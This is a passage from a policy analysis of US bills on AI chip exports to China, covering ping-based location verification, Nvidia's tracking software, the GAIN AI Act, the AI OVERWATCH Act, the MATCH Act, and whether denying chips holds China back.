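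A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one proves very little, because indirect cable routes, routers and congestion all add delay. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might reply in 8 milliseconds, which still rules out Shenzhen. If congestion pushed the reply to 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, and Shenzhen would be possible again. It therefore makes sense to respond to a slow reply by repeating the test or sending an inspector rather than accusing someone of smuggling.

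Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also discusses using past network data to estimate the most likely location. This is more precise but less secure than the simpler method, because it relies on what is normal for a network instead of a firm physical limit.

### What pings cannot catch

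The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. A smuggler could also keep the chip from connecting to the landmark servers. Regulators would then have to notice that the chip was not responding, which requires a list of the chips that should be responding. The optional register is therefore one of the most important parts of the bill.

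Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another machine, and someone who controlled a landmark could falsify its measurements. A chip in a forbidden place could also relay the challenge to a machine in a permitted one, which would reply in time. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes tying each reply to small timing differences inside the chip, which another chip would not reproduce.

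Pings also do not show who is using a chip. Servers that Megaspeed kept in Malaysia and rented to Alibaba would have passed every location check. The hawks need separate rules on remote access to stop such rentals.

### Tests and Nvidia's own software

The tests so far are encouraging but small. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100. They estimate that a full system would cost under $1 million for the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, a tiny fraction of the chips' price.

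*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports more detailed results from a test that used 167 public measurement servers. The test placed an older Nvidia chip, the V100, within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. It placed a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, within 44 km. The precision depended on how many servers were nearby. An error of 270 km would matter in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from China, but not in Singapore. Any serious system would need more servers near such borders.

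Nvidia has since built its own version. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had demonstrated optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software became part of Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that combines server data with communication delays.

On November 30, 2026, the day before House members questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are young cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool would verify chips' identity and location for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported that cloud companies in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to become official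 Nvidia partners.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a real deployment, though Megaspeed alone imported more chips. Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group, which puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, the checks can't distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait, but they can easily distinguish either from China.

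The bill would still be useful alongside Nvidia's requirement, because the company can drop its own policy at any time and a smuggler who buys servers through a distributor may never register as a cloud company. *5G CATS* (2026) also points out that the tool only reports a chip's location and leaves enforcement to someone else, and it proposes extra hardware that would act against a chip outside its permitted area.

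### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill three weeks before the committee vote. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, objected to blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other technology trade associations urged Congress to evaluate the technology with the industry and NIST, the federal standards agency, before requiring anything.

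Foster says that Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he discussed the technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, they said "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster sponsors the bill, so he is not a neutral source. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia has now developed it.

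Critics can therefore no longer credibly call basic location checks infeasible. Their objection that the checks are untested still has some force, because a tool that works with cooperative customers may fail against a well-funded smuggler. Supporters point out that Google already tracks the chips in its own data centres, but Google controls those buildings and has no reason to hide where its chips are. The industry's complaint about a blanket mandate for on-chip technology applies much more to the 2025 bill than to the committee's version, which would let Commerce rely on audits instead.

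Avellar and Grunewald make the best argument for going ahead with an imperfect system. They think verification is useful if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if some smugglers can evade it. They would use pings as the first check and send inspectors where something looked wrong. According to *5G CATS*, CSET also ranks the combination of pings and physical inspections as the most feasible option.

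### Kill switches and backdoors

A chip that can report its location raises the fear that the US government could also use it to spy on customers or shut down their machines. In July 2025, weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could track users or be remotely disabled. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* treats the episode as a warning about how foreign buyers may see built-in enforcement. The paper also recalls the public's rejection of the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device for which the US government would have held spare keys.

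The comparison with Clipper is weaker than it looks, because Clipper's spare keys would have given the government access to private messages, while a ping gives the server only a delay and a signature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says that modern chips can already prove their identity and configuration to a remote computer, so a software update would create no new hardware vulnerability. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that would reveal even less, by measuring its own distance from a landmark and confirming only that it is in an allowed area.

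Still, the critics have some reason to worry about what would follow location checks. The 2025 bill asked for a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them. The June 2026 amendment addresses this by stating that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip working outside a set area) or physical changes to hardware. But it doesn't forbid these measures, and it leaves Commerce's other export powers intact, so a foreign buyer who distrusts Washington would still want a clear prohibition.

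### Lost sales and faster licences

American companies could lose sales if foreign buyers distrust their chips, even if the chips are safe. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would make foreign buyers question the privacy and reliability of American technology. CSIS similarly thinks that more built-in enforcement could help foreign competitors. Nvidia's new policy will partly test this, since overseas neoclouds must now accept tracking or find another supplier.

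Supporters expect the opposite, because officials who can check where chips are may approve more sales to countries where they now fear smuggling. Both the 2025 bill and the June amendment ask Commerce to recommend where it could relax export rules for chips with these safeguards. This is a plausible bargain, but exporters would have to meet the requirement even if Commerce never acted on its recommendations.

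The June amendment also lets Commerce waive the requirements, but only if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and other export powers have not solved the problem of unregulated foreign chips. Commerce must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification, so it could not easily use the waiver to quietly favour Nvidia.

Some of the bill's business support comes from companies that would profit from it. NBC News reported in June 2026 that six companies that specialise in tracking sensitive technology had written in favour of the bill, saying it would make American chipmakers more competitive. The signatories include GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of the NBC story, reports that the companies acknowledged they would benefit because they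 develop location technology. They know the technology well, but their forecast of higher chip sales deserves as much scepticism as the chipmakers' forecast of lower sales.

### Predictable inspections and long deadlines

Other critics think the bill requires too little. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones. A data centre that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case show how elaborate the preparations can be. The word "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, but Commerce could satisfy the bill without them.

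Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper kind of surprise check. BIS would pick a chip's serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip in Shenzhen would be hard to get to the embassy in Kuala Lumpur in time. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so an occasional request would cause little disruption. The June amendment would allow Commerce to adopt a method like this if the method provided enough confidence that chips had not been diverted.

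The deadlines are a more serious weakness. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement might not apply until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be required until late 2030. By then several more generations of chips would have gone on sale. Commerce could move faster than the deadlines require, particularly now that Nvidia's software exists. But hawks in both parties support the bill partly because they think Commerce has been slow to act, and this version relies on Commerce to act quickly.

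Shao (2026), in a New York University law journal, argues that the bill's ambiguous wording and weak enforcement could leave smuggling unsolved while still harming the American chip industry. The June amendment addresses part of this by making any breach a violation of the main export control law, with its existing penalties, but it does not settle which checks companies will face.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would make smuggled chips far less useful to their buyers, but it would also give Washington something very close to the kill switch that foreign customers fear.

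## The GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act: who may buy the chips

In 2025, China hawks in the Senate tried to limit AI chip sales to China indirectly through the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on the chips. The bill failed. Its successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would restrict sales directly by temporarily banning sales of the best chips to China and letting Congress review other sales.

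### How the GAIN AI Act would work

Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act in September 2025 as an amendment to the defence bill. According to the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), they did so because Americans were waiting months for the latest chips while chips for embargoed countries and their close partners took up factory capacity.

In November they introduced a revised version as a separate bill, with Cotton, Schumer, the Republican Dave McCormick and the Democrat Chris Coons as co-sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) covers sales of advanced data-centre chips to companies based in China or another embargoed country, or whose parent company is based in one. A chip counts as advanced if export controls already cover it or if it crosses any of several technical thresholds.

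Most of these thresholds use total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the bill's threshold of 2,400. But the bill has a separate threshold for memory speed of 1,400 gigabytes per second, and the H20 reaches about 4,000. The bill would therefore cover the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rules. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, far above the 2,400 threshold.

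Commerce would have to refuse an export licence unless the seller certified four things:

- It had publicly offered the chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days, and had given preference to any who asked for them and promptly took steps to complete the purchase.
- It had no backlog of American orders for that chip, or for a comparable one that relies on a similar production process or supplies.
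- It could not reasonably foresee the sale causing such a backlog, or cutting production capacity for American customers, in the next 12 months.
- It was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans.

An invented example shows how this would work. Suppose a chipmaker can produce 100,000 chips next quarter and has orders for 135,000.

| Buyer | Chips ordered | Chips received if the seller serves China first | Chips received under the act |
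|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | 50,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| US start-ups and universities | 25,000 | 0 | 25,000 |
| Chinese internet company | 60,000 | 60,000 | 25,000 at most |

Under the act, the seller could certify that it had no backlog only once it could fill both American orders on a normal schedule. Filling them would leave 25,000 chips, which the seller would have to offer publicly. If another American company asked for 10,000, only 15,000 would remain for the Chinese buyer. If the seller expected that exporting even those would leave Americans short within a year, it could not sign the certificate, and the Chinese buyer would get none.

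The act would therefore come close to a ban during a shortage and do very little during a glut. If the H20 and Blackwell chips rely on similar production, a backlog of American orders for Blackwell could also stop exports of the H20, even if no American buyer wanted an H20.

### Microsoft against Nvidia

Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Microsoft stood to gain from priority in buying chips. The November version would also have exempted "trusted" American companies from some licence requirements when they sent chips to their own data centres in countries that were not of concern, provided they kept at least half their computing power in the United States.

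Gizmodo's *Nvidia Hates the GAIN AI Act* reported that ARI's president, Brad Carson, argued chips were so scarce that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use". In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, his colleague MacKenzie pointed to the B30A, a Blackwell-based chip that Nvidia was developing for China and that would be more powerful than the H100.

Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve anyone else, and that the bill was trying "to solve a problem that does not exist", according to Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*. If so, the right of first refusal would have done little more than delay Nvidia's sales by a few weeks. The 12-month forecast is a more serious burden, because demand changes quickly and the company would risk penalties for misrepresenting its order book.

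CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill also covered older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Supporters would say the bill covers them deliberately, since they still use scarce factory capacity. The objection is stronger when the older chips do not compete with newer ones for that capacity.

TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reported that Huang called the act "even more detrimental" than the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip sales to much of the world. The comparison had some basis in the September version, which required a licence for every country outside a list of close partners. It is hard to defend for the November version, which required a licence only for buyers tied to countries of concern.

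### How the act fell out of the 2026 defence bill

The House passed its defence bill on September 10, 2025, without the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act or the Remote Access Security Act, according to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). The Senate passed its version, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 in October, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The two chambers then had to agree on one text.

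David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure. The administration thought the bill would undermine its strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

Huang met Trump and then Republican senators in Washington in early December. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the Banking Committee, skipped the senators' meeting and told reporters he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on sales to China. Warren complained that Huang was lobbying Republicans in secret, Fortune (2025) reported.

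Congress left the act out of the final bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called this a major win for Nvidia. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act. But the White House also sided with Nvidia, and a Republican Congress might well have dropped the act for Trump even if Nvidia hadn't lobbied.

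### The H20 and H200 decisions

The administration had by then been easing limits on chip sales to China for months. When it let Nvidia resume H20 sales in summer 2025, it reportedly asked for 15 percent of the revenue, according to Particle News' *Nvidia Opposes GAIN AI Act as Congress Seeks to Prioritize US Access*. Days after the GAIN AI Act failed, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government.

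Commerce set the detailed terms in January 2026. It would consider each H200 application individually if the seller showed that American customers had enough supply and that production for China would not take factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips, and the buyer needed procedures to keep out forbidden users. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

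Two of these conditions closely resemble the GAIN AI Act. The administration had accepted that American buyers should come first, but it kept the decision within the Commerce Department and gave those buyers no right to claim a particular shipment.

Hawks objected that the government was taking a share of sales that its own rules treated as a security risk. A payment does not reduce what a Chinese company can do with a chip, and it gives the Treasury a reason to want more sales. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that documents showed the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. But actual H200 sales have stayed small, and by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed chips, according to Faisal.

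### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House in December 2025, and his Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 the next month. Banks backed it in the Senate. Unlike the GAIN AI Act's restrictions, the bill's restrictions don't depend on whether American customers are waiting for chips.

According to Faisal, the version now heading for the defence bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If it became law in December 2026, the ban would last until at least June 2028. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips, such as the H200.

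The bill's bar is stronger than its provision for congressional review. Congress already has a similar power to review foreign arms sales and has never stopped one with a resolution of disapproval. The president can veto such a resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump would be unlikely to sign a resolution against a sale that his own Commerce Department had approved. The review would still force the administration to tell Congress about sales in advance, which could discourage the more embarrassing ones.

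The time limit is also a concession. Blackwell will be an older chip by mid-2028, and Nvidia could then argue for selling it on the same grounds it used for the H200. Congress would have to pass another law to extend the ban.

### Chip-making machines and remote access

The MATCH Act, from Schumer and Ricketts, would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls. Faisal reported that negotiators softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned outright.

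The Remote Access Security Act would extend export control law to foreign customers who use American chips over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate has not. Commerce's rule of November 16, 2026 already restricts such use by Chinese AI firms, so the act would now mainly give that rule a firmer legal basis and make it harder for a later administration to drop. McCormick supports the AI OVERWATCH Act's language against remote access.

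### Which bills are in the 2027 defence bill

In July 2026 Senate leaders put the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act into a manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill. According to an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), this was a sign of broad support among senior senators, but the administration had not publicly stated its view. Senate Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

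The Chinese embassy condemned the three bills, and its spokesman, Liu Chang, said that "arbitrary disruption" of global supply chains served nobody's interest (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its own defence bill that month by only 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) still compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's version.

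Nvidia and AMD spent the autumn pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. In *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, Mills (2026) reported that Warren publicly warned against putting the companies' profits ahead of national security. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to keep chip controls out of the bill to protect the American industry.

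Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last important approval for adding the three bills to the defense bill. He did so on December 3, 2026, shortly before Huang testified to his committee, and after House and Senate leaders had already agreed. It was the first time Scott had signalled support for the bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

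Reports have differed on what the defence bill contains, partly because some described the July amendment as if the Senate had already adopted it. As of December 5, the agreed package includes these three chip bills:

- the AI OVERWATCH Act
- the Chip Security Act
- the MATCH Act

The Remote Access Security Act and the GAIN AI Act are not on that list. Congress had not published the final text or voted on it by December 5, so the terms could still change.

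Trump has not endorsed the package. On December 1 he played down calls for tougher controls on Blackwell, saying that Nvidia would soon make the chip obsolete and that Huang would then like to sell it to China. "That's a view that some people have," he added, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says Huang statement to Congress sounded 'very truthful'* (2026). His remarks were not a veto threat. A veto would mean rejecting the whole defence bill, and when Trump vetoed one in December 2020, Congress overrode him.

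### Does denying chips hold China back?

Nvidia and its allies argue that selling to China keeps the country dependent on American technology. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips also write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes it hard to switch. They also warn that a ban would send those customers and their money to Huawei. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used a version of this argument to defend the H20 sales in 2025.

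Hawks reply that computing power is China's main bottleneck in AI, so every American chip sold there makes Chinese companies more capable. The disagreement depends heavily on whether Huawei could make more chips if it had more customers. Suppose Chinese companies want 300,000 chips and Huawei can make only 100,000. Selling them 100,000 American chips would double their supply without reducing Huawei's sales. But if Huawei had idle factories, many of the American chips would replace Huawei's, and China would gain much less.

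The existing controls on equipment suggest that supply limits how many chips Huawei can sell. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell China its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, therefore makes advanced chips on older machines, which takes more steps and spoils more of the chips. American limits on high-bandwidth memory restrict Huawei's output further. Extra orders would therefore not quickly produce many more chips.

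The scale of Megaspeed's business with Alibaba also suggests that Huawei cannot meet Chinese companies' needs at home. If it could, they would have little reason to rent so much computing power from Nvidia chips abroad.

Huawei is improving, however, and DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have adapted models to run on its Ascend chips. That supports Nvidia's warning that Chinese developers will learn to work without its chips. But answering users' questions is easier to move to new chips than training a leading model, which requires many chips to work together reliably for weeks.

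The H200 decision partly tested the dependence argument, and the results are awkward for Nvidia. Washington allowed the sale of a much better chip than the H20, but China bought very few. Huang had said in December 2025 that he was unsure whether Beijing would accept it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). If the Chinese government is determined to build up its own chip industry, American sales can't keep the country dependent for long. The weak sales are also awkward for the hawks, because the H200 licences have so far given China little extra computing power.

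A ban reduces China's computing power now, but it also guarantees Huawei a market, which could strengthen Chinese chipmaking later. The MATCH Act tries to limit that effect by denying China the machines it needs to expand production. The hawks have the better case for the next few years because Huawei cannot expand production quickly. Their case is weaker over a decade or more, and it depends on allies such as the Netherlands and Japan continuing to cooperate.

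### The case against a race

Some critics reject the premise that the United States should treat AI as a race with China. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race could lead developers to neglect safety and make it harder for governments to cooperate. On this view, chip controls may be partly self-defeating, because they show Beijing that Washington wants to hold China back, which gives Chinese leaders a reason to hurry and to distrust any offer of a safety agreement.

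The hawks answer that China is already competing hard and would not slow down if Americans changed their language. They have a point, since Beijing set out to become self-sufficient in chips years before the 2022 controls. They can also argue that a larger lead would let American companies spend more time on safety without falling behind, and that China has more reason to negotiate when it is short of computing power.

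The argument about time works only if American AI companies use their lead to be careful. They also compete with each other, and keeping chips from China does not slow that competition. The bills regulate where chips go and who may buy them, but would not require the companies to spend any of the time gained on safety.
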